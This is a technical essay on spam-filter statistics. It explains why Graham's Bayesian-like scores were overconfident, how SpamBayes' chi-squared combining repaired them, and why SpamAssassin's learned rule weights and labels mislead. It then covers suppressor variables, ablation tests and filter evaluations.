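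Graham's central formula is naive Bayes with the prior left out, which, as one Slashdot reader pointed out, amounts to assuming that 50 percent of mail is spam. The reader was replying to Slashdot's *More on Bayesian Spam Filtering* (September 2002), which summarised an essay by Gary Robinson, who ran a company that worked on online trust and reputation, as saying that Graham's method had nothing Bayesian about it. That claim is too strong, though the doubling, the limits and the choice of fifteen tokens don't follow from Bayes' rule. The documentation of SpamAssassin, a filter that later adopted parts of the method, calls its version "Bayesian-like", which is about right.

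### Why the output was not a usable probability

A filter can use Bayes' rule and still produce scores that aren't accurate probabilities. If they were accurate, about one in a hundred messages that score .99 would be ham. Naive Bayes guarantees this only if the tokens are independent within each class. In his FAQ, Graham agreed that "sex" and "sexy" obviously don't meet this condition. He defended the method by saying that people had long violated the condition and that the method worked well in practice.

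Graham's formula sorts mail well, but dependent tokens make its scores far too confident. Suppose five HTML tokens always occur together and each has a p of .9. Seeing one of them gives a 90 percent chance of spam, and the other four add no information. The formula still multiplies the odds by 9 for each token, which gives odds of 59,049 to 1, or a score of .99998.

In *Introducing myself*, Peters (2002) gives the example of a message that contains the HTML tags for both a line break and a paragraph. It is no more likely to be spam than a message with only the line break tag, but the formula counts the two tags as separate evidence. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, clues such as "font" and "table" raised the spam scores of ordinary HTML messages, so the project removed most of these clues from the input.

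Graham ran into the problem when he made his tokens case-sensitive in late 2002. The filter then blocked a legitimate message from someone in Egypt who had written it entirely in capitals. Graham recognised that writing in capitals is one feature of a message, not a separate feature of each word. The earlier version, which ignored case, would have let the message through.

The scores also depend heavily on the limits of .01 and .99. The appendix to Graham's original essay lists fifteen tokens from one spam. Their probabilities combine to .9027, just above the cutoff. One of the tokens is "madam", which had a probability of .99 because it never occurred in his ham, although it wasn't common in his spam either. Without "madam", the score would have been .30 at most, whichever token replaced it.

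By January 2003 Graham had about 10,000 messages of each type and had widened the limits to .0001 and .9999, which he thought the larger collection justified. Moving the example's three tokens from the old upper limit to the new one, with nothing else changed, would raise the score from .9027 to .9999999. The supposed chance of a mistake would fall from about one in ten to about one in ten million because of a setting, although Graham had argued that a probability, unlike a score, leaves "little ambiguity about what it means".

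Conflicting evidence causes a similar problem. Each token at .99 multiplies the odds by 99, and each token at .01 divides them by 99. If a message has eight tokens at the upper limit and seven at the lower, seven pairs cancel out and the remaining token gives a score of .99. Because fifteen is odd, a message with all fifteen tokens at the limits can never score between .01 and .99. If a message has more than fifteen such tokens, the result can depend on which ones the program happens to list first. Graham noticed this too, and in the later version he gave slightly more extreme values to tokens that had occurred more often.

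In October 2002 Peters tested Graham's formula on inputs that contained no information, and posted the results in a mailing-list discussion with Robinson (2002). He drew 50 random numbers between 0 and 1, treated them as token probabilities and combined them with the formula, repeating this 5,000 times. The score was below .05 in 2,051 cases and .95 or more in 2,081. So 83 percent of the scores were nearly certain, split about evenly between spam and non-spam.

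Most scores fall near 0 or 1 because fifty random multipliers rarely cancel out. The natural logarithm of the combined odds has a standard deviation of about 12.8, and one standard deviation from even odds is about 370,000 to 1. A normal distribution that wide puts 82 percent of the scores below .05 or above .95, which is close to what Peters found. For fifteen random values, the number of tokens Graham's filter used, the same calculation gives about two-thirds. But his filter also picked the most extreme tokens in the message, which makes near-certain scores more common.

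This test is arguably unfair to Bayes' rule, because fifty clues of that strength would justify near certainty if every message were either typical spam or typical ham and the tokens were independent. The random inputs resemble neither kind of message, and Graham's formula has no third category. But some real messages don't fit either class well. Robinson's example is a friend who forwards a spam as part of a conversation about spam. Such a message contains strong evidence for both classes, yet the formula will usually give it a spam probability close to 0 or 1.

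The filter sorted mail well even though its description was inaccurate. In one month, Graham received about 1,750 spams, and four reached his inbox. He counted five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate messages, leaving out a few doubtful cases. Robinson (2002), in *chi-square*, quotes Peters, who thought that the strength of a handful of words is usually enough to decide a message. If ten strong tokens point towards spam and none point the other way, it makes no difference to the user whether the score should have been .98 or .9999999.

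### Robinson's repair

Robinson and Peters replaced the parts of the method that produced false certainty. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, first changes the treatment of rare words. He calculates p(w) from the share of spams and the share of hams that contain the word w, without doubling anything, and then adjusts it:

f(w) = (s × x + n × p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of messages that contain the word, x is the probability assumed for a word that has never occurred, and s is the strength of that assumption. Robinson suggests starting with x = .5 and s = 1. A word that has occurred in one spam and no ham has a p(w) of 1, but its f(w) is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = .75. As n grows, f(w) moves towards p(w).

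Two tokens from Graham's mail show the difference. "Dalco" occurred three times in his spam and "optmails", as part of a link, 1,223 times. Neither occurred in his ham. Graham wrote that his old method gave both a probability of .99, which didn't feel right to him. (The code in his original essay would have skipped "dalco" as too rare, so he had presumably changed the minimum.) If each occurrence was in a separate message, Robinson's formula gives "dalco" .875 and "optmails" .9996. Robinson's adjustment is Bayesian in the usual sense, because it starts with a prior belief about a word and updates it as messages arrive.

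According to Peters, SpamBayes also removed Graham's other adjustments: the doubling, the limits, the minimum count and the special value for unknown words. This let the filter benefit from many more tokens. With the limits in place, using more than 16 tokens had only led to more scores that were wildly wrong on messages with conflicting evidence. Without the adjustments, results kept improving up to about 40 tokens, and the program considered up to 150.

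Robinson's first replacement for the combining formula had the opposite problem. It was based on a kind of average, so adding evidence of the same strength barely changed the result. In Peters's test with random inputs, all 5,000 scores were between .35 and .65, which is reasonable. But when he added fifty values of .99 to the fifty random ones, the average score rose only to .70. The best cutoff between ham and spam was also hard to find and varied from one user's mail to another's.

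The version that SpamBayes kept uses a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for combining the results of separate tests. Suppose that n numbers are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. Then −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms follows a known distribution, chi-squared with 2n degrees of freedom. (Robinson's first message about this left out the minus sign. Peters (2002), in *spamprob combining*, noticed because a chi-squared value can't be negative.) The filter calculates this quantity twice:

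ham statistic = −2 × [ln f(w1) + … + ln f(wn)]

spam statistic = −2 × [ln(1 − f(w1)) + … + ln(1 − f(wn))]

The ham statistic becomes large when many tokens have an f(w) near 0, and the spam statistic when many have one near 1. The filter then compares each with the chi-squared distribution. H is the probability that random numbers would give a smaller ham statistic than this message does, and S is the same for the spam statistic. (Robinson's article defines both the other way round, so that values near 0 mean strong evidence.) The final score is:

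score = (S − H + 1) / 2

A message scores close to 1 when S is near 1 and H is near 0, and close to 0 when those values are reversed. The mailing-list message *Mozilla SpamBayes "porting"* gives the example of an email with 131 tokens, and therefore 262 degrees of freedom. Its spam statistic of 271.8 gives an S of .674, and its ham statistic of 220.2 gives an H of .029. The score is (.674 − .029 + 1) / 2, or .823.

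The difference from Graham's formula is greatest when the evidence conflicts. For the earlier message with eight tokens at .99 and seven at .01, S is .99999 and H is .99976. Both are close to 1, so they cancel out and the score is .5001, whereas Graham's formula gives .99. Rob Hooft, another contributor, supplied this way of combining S and H. It replaced a ratio that, according to *Perhaps a level header would be useful?*, another message to the list, gave wrong results for this kind of mail.

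Random inputs also no longer produce false certainty. Peters reported that S and H are uniformly distributed for such inputs, so S exceeds .95 only about 5 percent of the time.

Robinson argues that his method also avoids the problem of dependent tokens. Fisher's calculation tests the hypothesis that a message is a random collection of independent words. Everyone knows this is false, and the filter only uses the result to see in which direction the hypothesis fails. This argument seems to overstate how well the method handles dependence. With a single token at .9 the new score is .9, and with five copies of that token it is .995, although the evidence is the same. That is much better than Graham's .99998 but still too high. Peters thought that repeated HTML clues distorted the results of almost every combining method, and SpamBayes kept removing them from the input after it adopted chi-squared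 combining. Robinson writes that nobody knows whether his method did better in tests than naive Bayes because of how it handles dependence.

SpamBayes uses the middle of the new scale for a third label, "unsure". The user sets two cutoffs, and the filter labels messages that score between them as unsure so that a person can look at them. A third label would have been of little use under Graham's formula because so few messages had scores in the middle.

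### The test on 34,000 messages

Hours after settling the formula with Robinson, Peters tested it on 20,000 hams and 14,000 spams. He split the mail into ten parts and tested the filter on each part after training it on the other nine. Peters (2002) reported in *spamprob combining* that, with a cutoff of .70, the filter made 3 false positives and 11 false negatives. The project's previous default had made 2 and 11.

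That default was already a modified filter that used Robinson's first combining method, so the comparison doesn't measure the improvement over Graham's filter. Peters reported only that Graham's formula had made more mistakes on the same mail, and that every mistake had a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. The previous default had also needed a very carefully chosen cutoff to do as well as it did.

The total number of errors therefore rose by one, but most of them now had scores in an uncertain middle range. Peters looked at the 26 messages that scored between .50 and .80, a range he had suggested earlier. They made up less than 0.08 percent of the mail but included 9 of the 14 errors. About one in three of them was on the wrong side of the cutoff, compared with about 1 in 6,800 of the remaining messages. Someone who checked those 26 messages by hand would be left with two false positives and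 three false negatives. This is one test on one collection of mail, though SpamBayes reports that many other testers had excellent results.

The new score, produced by chi-squared combining, is still not the probability that a message is spam. Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, wrote that chi-squared combining "doesn't even pretend" to compute one. He explained that scores near 1 mean spam, scores near 0 mean ham, and scores close to .5 mean that the evidence is too mixed for the system to guess. One of the two remaining false positives, a message in which a real person quoted a Nigerian scam, scored .99999993. If that were a probability, only about one in 14 million messages with that score would be ham, but Peters had found one among 20,000 hams.

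The repaired filter therefore produced the kind of number Graham had criticised, a score without a natural unit. Peters's description of that score is closer to what the program computes than "an actual probability" was to what Graham's computed, but it isn't quite complete. According to SpamBayes, a message unlike anything in the training mail has a low S and a low H, which also gives a score near .5. Such a score can therefore mean strong evidence on both sides or hardly any, and a user has to look at S and H separately to find out which.

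## Reading learned weights: SpamAssassin's scores and rule labels

SpamAssassin, whose documentation calls its token statistics "Bayesian-like", uses the kind of point score that Graham wanted to replace. It applies hundreds of rules to each message. Every rule has a short English label and a score, the number of points it adds to the message's total when it matches. The labels are the developers' description of what the rules look for, and the scores are the model's weights. The project publishes both, so a user can read the whole model in a text file. Users have still misread the model, because a score does not measure how strongly a rule indicates spam, and a label can be wrong about what its rule matches.

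### How the scores add up and where they come from

By default, SpamAssassin marks a message as spam when its total reaches 5.0. For a full installation, Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* from the 3.1 series lists 0.997 points for a subject line in capitals, 2.043 for a mention of an online pharmacy and 1.639 for a link to a site on the SBL blocklist. A message with only these three features totals 4.679, so SpamAssassin does not mark it as spam.

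The token statistics affect the total through separate rules. SpamAssassin uses them to compute a spam probability and has one rule for each of nine probability bands, from BAYES_00 (0 to 1 percent) to BAYES_99 (99 to 100 percent). If the pharmacy message has a probability of 70 percent, BAYES_60 fires and adds 1 point, which raises the total to 5.679 and sends the message to the spam folder.

Each rule can have four scores, one for each combination of using or not using the token statistics and the network tests. Network tests check whether outside services have recorded a sender or a link from earlier spam.

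Volunteers supply the training data by running the rules over mail they have already sorted and sending in logs of which rules fired. Apache SpamAssassin's *These Rescoring Runs Have Finished* describes this procedure for version 3.0.0. A program then looks for scores that produce few errors, counting false positives more heavily. The project aimed for about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages.

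Before 3.0 that program was a genetic algorithm, which keeps many candidate lists of scores, drops those that make the most errors, and mixes and alters the rest. From 3.0 on, the Apache SpamAssassin wiki explains, the project used a much faster perceptron written by Henry Stern. A perceptron is a single unit of a neural network. For each message it computes:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1 × x1 + … + wn × xn + b))

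Here x is 1 for a rule that fired and 0 for one that didn't, w is the rule's weight, and b is a constant. The output is near 1 for spam and near 0 for ham. In the usual form of the method, the program then adjusts every weight a little:

change in w = step size × (label − output) × slope × x

The slope is output × (1 − output). A rule that did not fire has an x of 0, so its weight stays the same. If the other rules have already brought the output close to the correct label, the difference in brackets is close to 0 and no weight changes much. A rule therefore gains little weight from spam that other rules already catch. At the end, the program converts the weights into points.

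People also limited the scores that training could choose. In *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (2003), a ticket in Apache SpamAssassin's bug tracker, a developer quotes the code that set the limits. The least useful rules could score between 0 and 1, and the most useful between 1 and 3. The code then multiplied the upper limit by 1.5 for reliable signs of spam, which allowed 4.5 points, and by 2.2 for reliable signs of ham, which allowed −6.6. A user had complained that BAYES_10 subtracted up to 6.4 points while BAYES_90 added only 4.1, although the two seemed to be equally strong evidence. At least part of that difference came from the two multipliers rather than from anything the algorithm had learned about mail.

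The large negative scores suited the mail in the training collection, but spammers could read them too and began to forge the signs of ham, such as the header lines of respectable mail programs. The developers trained version 2.54 with tighter limits. One developer checked 158 spams that the old scores had missed. Thirteen had totals below zero under the old scores, and none did under the new ones. On another developer's older collection, however, the new scores raised the share of missed spam from 12.3 to 13.3 percent.

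Limits of this kind probably also explain some identical scores in the 3.1 file. The rule for mail that involves china.com and the rule for headers "in order found in spam" have the same four scores, 1.440, 1.440, 1.665 and 1.800. Two unrelated rules are unlikely to get scores that match to three decimal places unless training pushed both to the same ceiling.

### Why 99 percent could score less than 80 percent

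Users expected BAYES_99 to be worth more than BAYES_80. A guide published by Packt told readers that the bands above 60 percent get "an increasingly high score", though it added that the points have no direct relationship to the probability. The scores that training produced for the 3.0 series did not follow that order:

| Rule | Spam probability | Learned, without network tests | Learned, with network tests | Set by hand |
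|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAYES_80 | 80–95% | 3.608 | 2.087 | 2.0 |
| BAYES_95 | 95–99% | 3.514 | 2.063 | 3.0 |
| BAYES_99 | 99–100% | 4.070 | 1.886 | 3.5 |

On the project's wiki, Apache SpamAssassin explains that messages with a high Bayes probability will most likely trigger other rules too. Training can therefore lower the Bayes score to prevent false positives, and the spam still reaches 5 points. This accounts for a low score on BAYES_99, but not for a higher one on BAYES_80. A small example can supply the missing step. Suppose the training mail contains only these messages, and call the four rule scores p (BAYES_99), q (BAYES_80), r (a link blocklist) and s (text in capitals):

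| Messages | Rules that fire | Condition for a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 900 spams | BAYES_99 and the blocklist | p + r ≥ 5 |
| 90 spams | BAYES_80 and capitals | q + s ≥ 5 |
| 1 ham | BAYES_99 and capitals | p + s < 5 |
| 3 hams | BAYES_80 | q < 5 |

BAYES_99 is a much stronger sign of spam than BAYES_80. It matches 900 spam messages for one ham message, while BAYES_80 matches 30. But the second and third conditions can both hold only if q, the score for BAYES_80, is larger than p, the score for BAYES_99. Any set of scores that sorts every message correctly must therefore score BAYES_80 higher, as p = 1.9, q = 2.6, r = 4.0 and s = 2.5 do.

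This depends on the overlap between BAYES_99 and the blocklist. Without network tests, the blocklist never fires, and the first condition becomes p ≥ 5. The trained scores must now either miss 900 spams or block one ham. If they block the ham, p is at least 5 and q stays below 5, so the expected order returns. The real scores moved in the same direction. The same BAYES_99 rule had 4.070 points without network tests and 1.886 with them.

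Other rules changed just as much. In Apache SpamAssassin's list of tests for the 3.0 series, the rule labeled "Online Pharmacy" is worth 2.730 points without token statistics or network tests and 2.895 with token statistics alone, but 0 in both configurations with network tests. The blocklists presumably caught the same spam by its links. In the 3.1 series, the rule is worth about 2 points even with network tests.

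A low score for BAYES_99 was a problem for people whose spam triggered no other rule. Jessen (2006) quotes one such openSUSE user, who had raised the rule's score to 5 points so that it could block a message by itself. Jessen ran a mail service without the Bayes rules and reported that SpamAssassin still caught 95 to 98 percent of spam. Both experiences fit the project's explanation, because the other rules catch most of the spam that BAYES_99 catches, and some users get more of the rest than others.

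The developers eventually overrode the trained scores for the Bayes rules. A comment in the 3.1 score file describes these scores as now "unmutable" and cites a bug tracker discussion. In that file, BAYES_99 scores 3.5 points with or without network tests, and the scores rise steadily from band to band.

In April 2006, a user on the project's mailing list wrote that the perceptron had given BAYES_99 a score of 1.89 in the training run for version 3.1.0 and that the developers had raised it to 3.50. But the same user's table listed 1.89 next to the statistics for 3.0, and the score files support the table. Apache SpamAssassin's *50 scores.cf.auto*, which matches the 3.0 series, has 1.886, and the list of tests for 3.0 already has 3.5 with network tests and the learned 4.070 without them. Most likely, training produced 1.886 for 3.0, the developers replaced it with 3.5 during the 3.0 series,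 and they extended the replacement to installations without network tests in 3.1.

The user offered four possible reasons for the low score:

- Some of the volunteers' ham was really spam, so BAYES_99 seemed to cause false positives together with many other rules.
- The perceptron was faulty.
- Genuine false positives of BAYES_99 did tend to trigger many other rules, and the perceptron was right to cap the score.
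- One volunteer had badly trained token statistics.

He doubted the second because the perceptron's scores for 3.0 had been fine. That argument fails if 1.886 was itself a 3.0 score. A better reason for doubt is that the genetic algorithm also produced a reversal. In version 2.50, BAYES_00 subtracted 6.4 points and BAYES_01, the next band up, subtracted 6.6.

He also compared how often BAYES_99 fired in the statistics for 3.0 and 3.1. It fired on 89.39 percent of spam and 0.0335 percent of ham in the first set, and on 86.74 percent and 0.0396 percent in the second. Spam was about 2,670 times as likely as ham to trigger the rule in the first set and about 2,190 times as likely in the second. The rule was an excellent sign of spam in both sets, but these hit rates can't be used to choose between the four reasons, because they describe one rule at a time and the dispute was about which rules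 fire together.

They do give a reason for caution. A rate of 0.0396 percent is one ham in 2,525. If BAYES_99 were worth 5 points, it could by itself use up almost the whole allowance of one false positive in 2,500, unless rules with negative scores lowered the totals of some of those messages. To test the first and fourth reasons, someone would have to read the hams that triggered the rule. At the 3.1 rate, the roughly 541,000 hams in the project's next scoring run would include about 214 of them, few enough to read in a day.

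Another user replied that BAYES_99 and the other rules were not independent and that the perceptron had "artificially" lowered BAYES_99's score. He had seen dozens of spams get through with only that rule firing, and he too used a score of 5. But the project was choosing one score for everyone, and a score too low for his mail may still have been the best one for the pooled mail of all the volunteers. Each user could check a change against their own ham.

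Setting the scores by hand created a risk that a new rule would be left out. In February 2014 administrators traced a sudden filtering problem to BAYES_999, a new rule for the very top of the scale. Kalnozols (2014), in *spamassassin*, describes adding an entry for it to the block of fixed Bayes scores. A rule without an entry gets SpamAssassin's default of 1 point. If the new rule fired in place of BAYES_99, the most certain spam would have gained fewer points than spam in the band below it, this time because of a missing entry.

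### The rule that treated 2010 as the far future

Another SpamAssassin rule, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, had the label "The date is grossly in the future." The rule searched a message's date line for "20" followed by a digit from 1 to 9 and then any digit, so it matched every year from 2010 to 2099. It did not compare the message's date with the current one, as a reader would expect from the label.

Until the end of 2009 the label was right about almost all mail, because only a forged date or a badly set clock could produce such a year. Hardly any ham would have matched the rule when the project trained the scores for version 3.2 in early 2007, so a high score would have caused few false positives. The rule added between 2.075 and 3.554 points to a message's score, depending on the configuration.

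*DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX* (Uhlar, March 2008) was the first complaint about those points. Uhlar noted that DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX, which does compare the date with the time of receipt, as described in its label, also fired on such messages. Together the two rules added 5.974, 7.283, 6.152 or 4.627 points, depending on the configuration, so in three of the four configurations a wrong date was enough for SpamAssassin to mark a message as spam. In the ticket, which has the severity "trivial", Uhlar asked the developers to lower the score of FH_DATE_PAST_20XX.

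In November 2008 Lee Maguire commented on the ticket that the rule would begin to fire on legitimate mail in 14 months. He asked for a prompt correction because many people never update the copy of SpamAssassin that comes with their operating system. On 30 June 2009 the developer Justin Mason changed the pattern in the project's development code so that it started at 2020.

Users of the 3.2 series never received this change. They got their rules from releases or through an update tool called sa-update, and the developers added the correction to neither. The last update for 3.2 had a higher revision number than Mason's change, so the project apparently published new rules after fixing the problem but left the fix out.

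On 1 January 2010 the rule began to fire on ordinary mail. On a full installation it added 3.188 points, so any legitimate message with another 1.812 points or more went to the spam folder. In *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*, O'Shea (2010) announced that the bug affected versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 and could add up to 3.6 points, and that an update had been available since about 19:00 UTC that day.

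Even then, some update files still contained the old pattern, according to comments in Apache SpamAssassin's *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010). Some installations had another copy in a third-party rule file. One administrator installed the correct rules on 9 January but still saw 3.188 points on every message because he had been restarting the wrong program.

Several people objected that the correction would only postpone the problem to 2020. SpamAssassin already had a function that compares a message's date with its arrival time, and one commenter proposed using it with a limit of 8,760 hours (one year), which would have made the label true. The developers treated the new pattern as a stopgap and opened separate tickets for a lasting solution, probably removing the rule.

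Maguire found this error by reading the rule's pattern, which was far easier than exposing it with a test. Before 2010, a tester would have had to set the computer's clock forward and then send a message with the matching date. Sending a message dated 2010 without changing the clock would not have worked, because in 2008 that date really was in the future. Removing the rule and measuring the change in errors would not have exposed the problem before 2010 either. Nobody could have found it from the score, which was reasonable for the mail of 2007.

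### When an unrelated input earns a large weight

BAYES_99 had a low score although it was strongly related to spam. Conversely, an input can get a large weight even though it is unrelated to the label, in which case statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used simple examples to show how such variables mislead researchers who use a model's weights to locate the source of a signal in the brain.

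Their argument carries over to mail. Suppose that spam has more links than ham, that long messages also have more links, and that spam and ham are equally long on average. Let c be 1 for spam and −1 for ham, and let d be a message's length relative to the average, in standard deviations. On a suitable scale:

links = c + d

length = d

The best filter subtracts one from the other:

score = links − length = c

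The filter makes no errors, and its two inputs have weights of 1 and −1. The weight on length is as large in magnitude as the weight on links, although length alone is no help in predicting whether a message is spam. The filter uses length to correct for the links that are due to the message being long. If lengths follow a normal distribution and half the mail is spam, a filter that used only links would misclassify about 16 percent of messages.

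The weight of −1 means that, of two messages with the same number of links, the longer one is more likely to be legitimate. It would be wrong to conclude from this weight that long messages are usually legitimate.

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights of a linear model into what they call an activation pattern, which shows how each input varies with the signal the model extracts. For a model with one output:

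pattern value of an input = Cov(input, output) / Var(output)

In the example, the pattern value is 1 for links and 0 for length, which correctly shows that only links carry information about spam by themselves. But the pattern value would be the wrong figure for checking a developer's statement that the filter ignores length. The nonzero weight on length shows that the filter uses it on every message, yet the pattern value of 0 would seem to confirm the developer's statement.

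More elaborate explanation methods have the same difficulty. Wilming and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, found that many popular methods gave importance to suppressors in artificial data. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), they derived formulas for a problem with two inputs and showed that most of the methods they studied must give the suppressor importance when the inputs share noise. They count this as a failure of the methods, which seems right if an explanation is supposed to show what distinguishes spam from ham, but much less so if it is supposed to show what the classifier computes. The filter in the example uses length, so a method that gave length no importance would misdescribe it.

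SpamAssassin's 2003 training code ruled out most suppressors. It disabled any spam rule that did not match clearly more spam than ham, and it did not allow spam rules to have negative scores. A rule for long messages would match both equally and get 0 points. These restrictions can reduce accuracy, as the example shows, but they make the sign of a score safe to interpret. The size of the score still depends on the other rules.

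### What the scores can settle

Because a message's total is the sum of its rules' scores, a reader can calculate exactly how removing a rule would change that total. Without the pharmacy rule, for example, the pharmacy message would have had 3.636 points and reached the inbox. A rule with a score of 0 does not run. If a developer claimed that the filter ignored capitals in the subject line, the 0.997 points it assigns for them would refute the claim.

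It is harder to tell from the scores why training chose them. In Apache SpamAssassin's *3.2.0 rescoring* (2007), a developer was surprised that the rule RCVD_FORGED_WROTE had a learned score of 0, although it fired on 14.7 percent of spam and on no ham. A colleague thought this unlikely but possible if other rules caught the same messages. The developer suspected a bug. He had already found errors in the training scripts, and he later saw the perceptron giving rules either 0 points or the most their limits allowed. A rule can score 0 because it is redundant or because the training program is broken, and it took repeated runs to tell that something was wrong.

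He went back to the genetic algorithm, which took eight hours but needed no tuning. For installations with token statistics and no network tests, it produced 0.08 percent false positives and 3.29 percent false negatives, against 0.12 and 5.51 percent for the best perceptron run. Its scores also reversed the order of two trust levels on a list of senders called DNSWL, taking away 0.498 points for "medium" trust and 0.698 for "low" trust. The top level had so few hits that training gave it no score, leaving it with a default of −1. Someone involved with the list asked for −1, −4 and −8 instead, and the developer agreed to try to restore them by hand.

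The score file does not show which numbers have this kind of history, and its comments may not help. The header in a 2013 version of Apache SpamAssassin's *50 scores* still lists a perceptron as the source of the scores. Unless the project had returned to the perceptron, that description was six years out of date.

A rule's score also doesn't reflect how often the rule fires. The largest score in the 3.1 file, 1,000 points, is for GTUBE, a fixed string of characters that administrators send themselves to check that the filter is running. Deleting that rule would not affect ordinary mail.

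## Removing inputs to see what the classifier relies on

The effect of removing an input is harder to calculate for most classifiers than for SpamAssassin. In SpamBayes, which uses chi-squared combining, the effect of removing a token depends on what else the message contains. A neural network may have no single number that corresponds to an input. In such cases, the tester has to remove the input, run the classifier and see what changes.

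An ablation of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose the input. A claim about "the sender", for example, covers every header field that could reveal who sent the message.
2. Choose how to remove it. The tester can delete the input, replace it with a fixed value, permute it (shuffle its values among the examples), or swap it for a matched alternative, which changes that input and nothing else.
3. Decide whether to train the classifier again without the input.
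4. Measure the change on held-out data, which training did not use.
5. Repeat the procedure with other random seeds or other splits of the data, to see how much the result varies by chance.

### A filter that took 2001 as a sign of ham

Several people trained SpamBayes on current spam and old ham. According to SpamBayes, the filter very quickly learned to treat a date in 2001 as a sign of ham. The year was a shortcut that separated the spam and ham in the training mail but had nothing to do with whether a message was legitimate.

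Suppose that one of these people had said that the filter goes by a message's wording, and that the training mail consisted of 1,000 hams from 2001 and 1,000 spams from 2002. Robinson's formula then gives the token "2001" a spam probability of .0005 and the token "2002" one of .9995. The message to test is a ham from 2001 with nine other tokens, each with a probability of .2. These numbers are invented, but the scores follow from them:

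| What the tester does to the year | Year in the message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2001 | .001 |
| Deletes it | None | .02 |
| Replaces it with a year the filter has never seen | 1995 | .03 |
| Permutes it among hams and spams | 2001 or 2002, with equal chance | .001 or .29 |
| Swaps it for the year of the spam | 2002 | .29 |

Meyer explains in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* that, by default, SpamBayes labels a message as unsure if its score is between .20 and .90. The message still counts as ham when its year is deleted, but it becomes unsure when the year is replaced with that of the spam. A user who only deleted the year might therefore conclude that it makes no practical difference. Deleting the year only removes evidence for ham, while swapping it also adds strong evidence for spam. The swap is the better test here because new legitimate mail does arrive dated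 2002.

Retraining the filter would make no difference in this example. SpamBayes calculates each token's probability separately, so the other nine tokens would keep their values if the year were removed from the training mail. In SpamAssassin, where training sets all the scores together, other rules could gain points. Token probabilities can also change in SpamBayes if it trains only on messages it got wrong or was unsure about, as the project recommends, because without the year it would make different mistakes and so learn from different messages.

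The choice of held-out data is easy to get wrong. The SpamBayes developers held out one part of the mail at a time, as in Peters's test on 34,000 messages. If all the ham is from 2001 and the spam is from other years, the same is true of the held-out mail. The year helps the filter in every round, so removing the year can only make the results look worse. The tester needs ham and spam from the same period to expose the shortcut.

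The last step is harder to apply to SpamBayes because counting tokens involves no random seed, but the tester can vary the split of the mail instead. Neural networks do vary with the seed, which matters when the effect is small. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a language classifier lost 0.20 percentage points of accuracy, or 20 examples in 10,000, without a component meant to discourage shortcuts. If a classifier is right about 90 percent of the time, its measured accuracy on 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.3 points from the choice of examples alone. The paper describes the drop as consistent, but a reader would need the result of each run to judge that.

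The SpamBayes developers' first test collection combined legitimate messages from a busy mailing list with spam from somewhere else, and the headers contained many clues to where a message came from. A filter that used the headers could have scored very well by recognising the mailing list, so the developers ignored headers completely at first and looked for more information in the message bodies. One of their first changes, splitting links into special tokens, halved the false negatives.

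Such clues can also arise in a single person's mail. Meyer ran SpamBayes on several collections for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs public tests of search and filtering software. In one collection, 48 percent of the ham came from mailing lists. Meyer thinks that the tokens that lists add to every message became very strong signs of ham, which would explain why the filter let through 40 spams sent to lists when it trained on every message. Nobody had combined mail from different sources here, and the list tokens did predict ham in that mailbox, but they would still be a shortcut if the developer said that the filter recognised spam by its content.

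Deleting the list tokens and sorting the 40 messages again could test Meyer's explanation. The same filter let through 147 spams about sex. Meyer suggests that either the person's legitimate mail often mentioned sex or these spams were mostly images, which SpamBayes did not read. Retraining the filter without the legitimate messages about sex would help to decide between these two explanations.

### When one part can stand in for another

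Once the SpamBayes developers had mail from suitable sources, they found that message bodies alone or headers alone gave very good classifiers, though using both worked best. A tester who removes only the headers will therefore see little change and could report that the filter doesn't depend on them. Removing only the bodies could lead another tester to report the same about the text. These reports can't both be right, because the filter must use at least one of the two to classify mail.

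Headers and bodies carry some of the same information, as do the ratings of words and faces in the interview model, so the tester has to remove each separately and both together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so testers usually remove inputs in groups.

Testing options as a group also has a disadvantage, because the result can't show which option helped. One of Meyer's versions of SpamBayes turned on nearly all the optional ways of making tokens, to see whether users who switch everything on are right to do so. He hoped good options would make up for any bad one, but acknowledged that each should ideally have its own test.

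The most detailed comparison of a spam filter's parts comes from Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*. They used 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, and presented them to each filter in their original order. After each message, the filter learned the correct label. For SpamAssassin 2.63 they tested the hand-written rules alone, the learned token statistics alone, and both together:

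| Configuration | Ham marked as spam (of 9,038) | Spam let through (of 40,048) | Chance that a random spam scores below a random ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and learning | 6 (0.07%) | 605 (1.51%) | 0.06% |
| Learning only | 15 (0.17%) | 840 (2.10%) | 0.15% |
| Rules only | 17 (0.19%) | 3,802 (9.49%) | 0.80% |

SpamAssassin let through another 235 spams without the rules and another 3,197 without the learning component. Learning was therefore much harder to replace, at least when the filter received perfect feedback. But how much the rules appear to contribute depends on the baseline. They caught 90.5 percent of the spam on their own, while adding them to the learning component raised the share caught by only 0.6 percentage points.

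When Cormack and Lynam tested the learning component alone, they also lowered the cutoff for spam from 5 points to 0, presumably because the component could seldom reach 5 points without the rules. This change doesn't affect the last column of the table, which depends only on how the filter ranks the messages. The full filter still comes first in that column.

How much the rules contribute depends on the cutoff. When Cormack and Lynam calculated the cutoff that would have produced the fewest total errors, the full filter and the learning component alone both misclassified 0.69 percent of the mail, so by that measure the rules contributed nothing. But these cutoffs would have blocked 1.62 percent of legitimate mail with the full filter and 1.97 percent with learning alone, which Cormack and Lynam consider unacceptable. The rules helped mostly at the strict settings that people use to protect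 legitimate mail.

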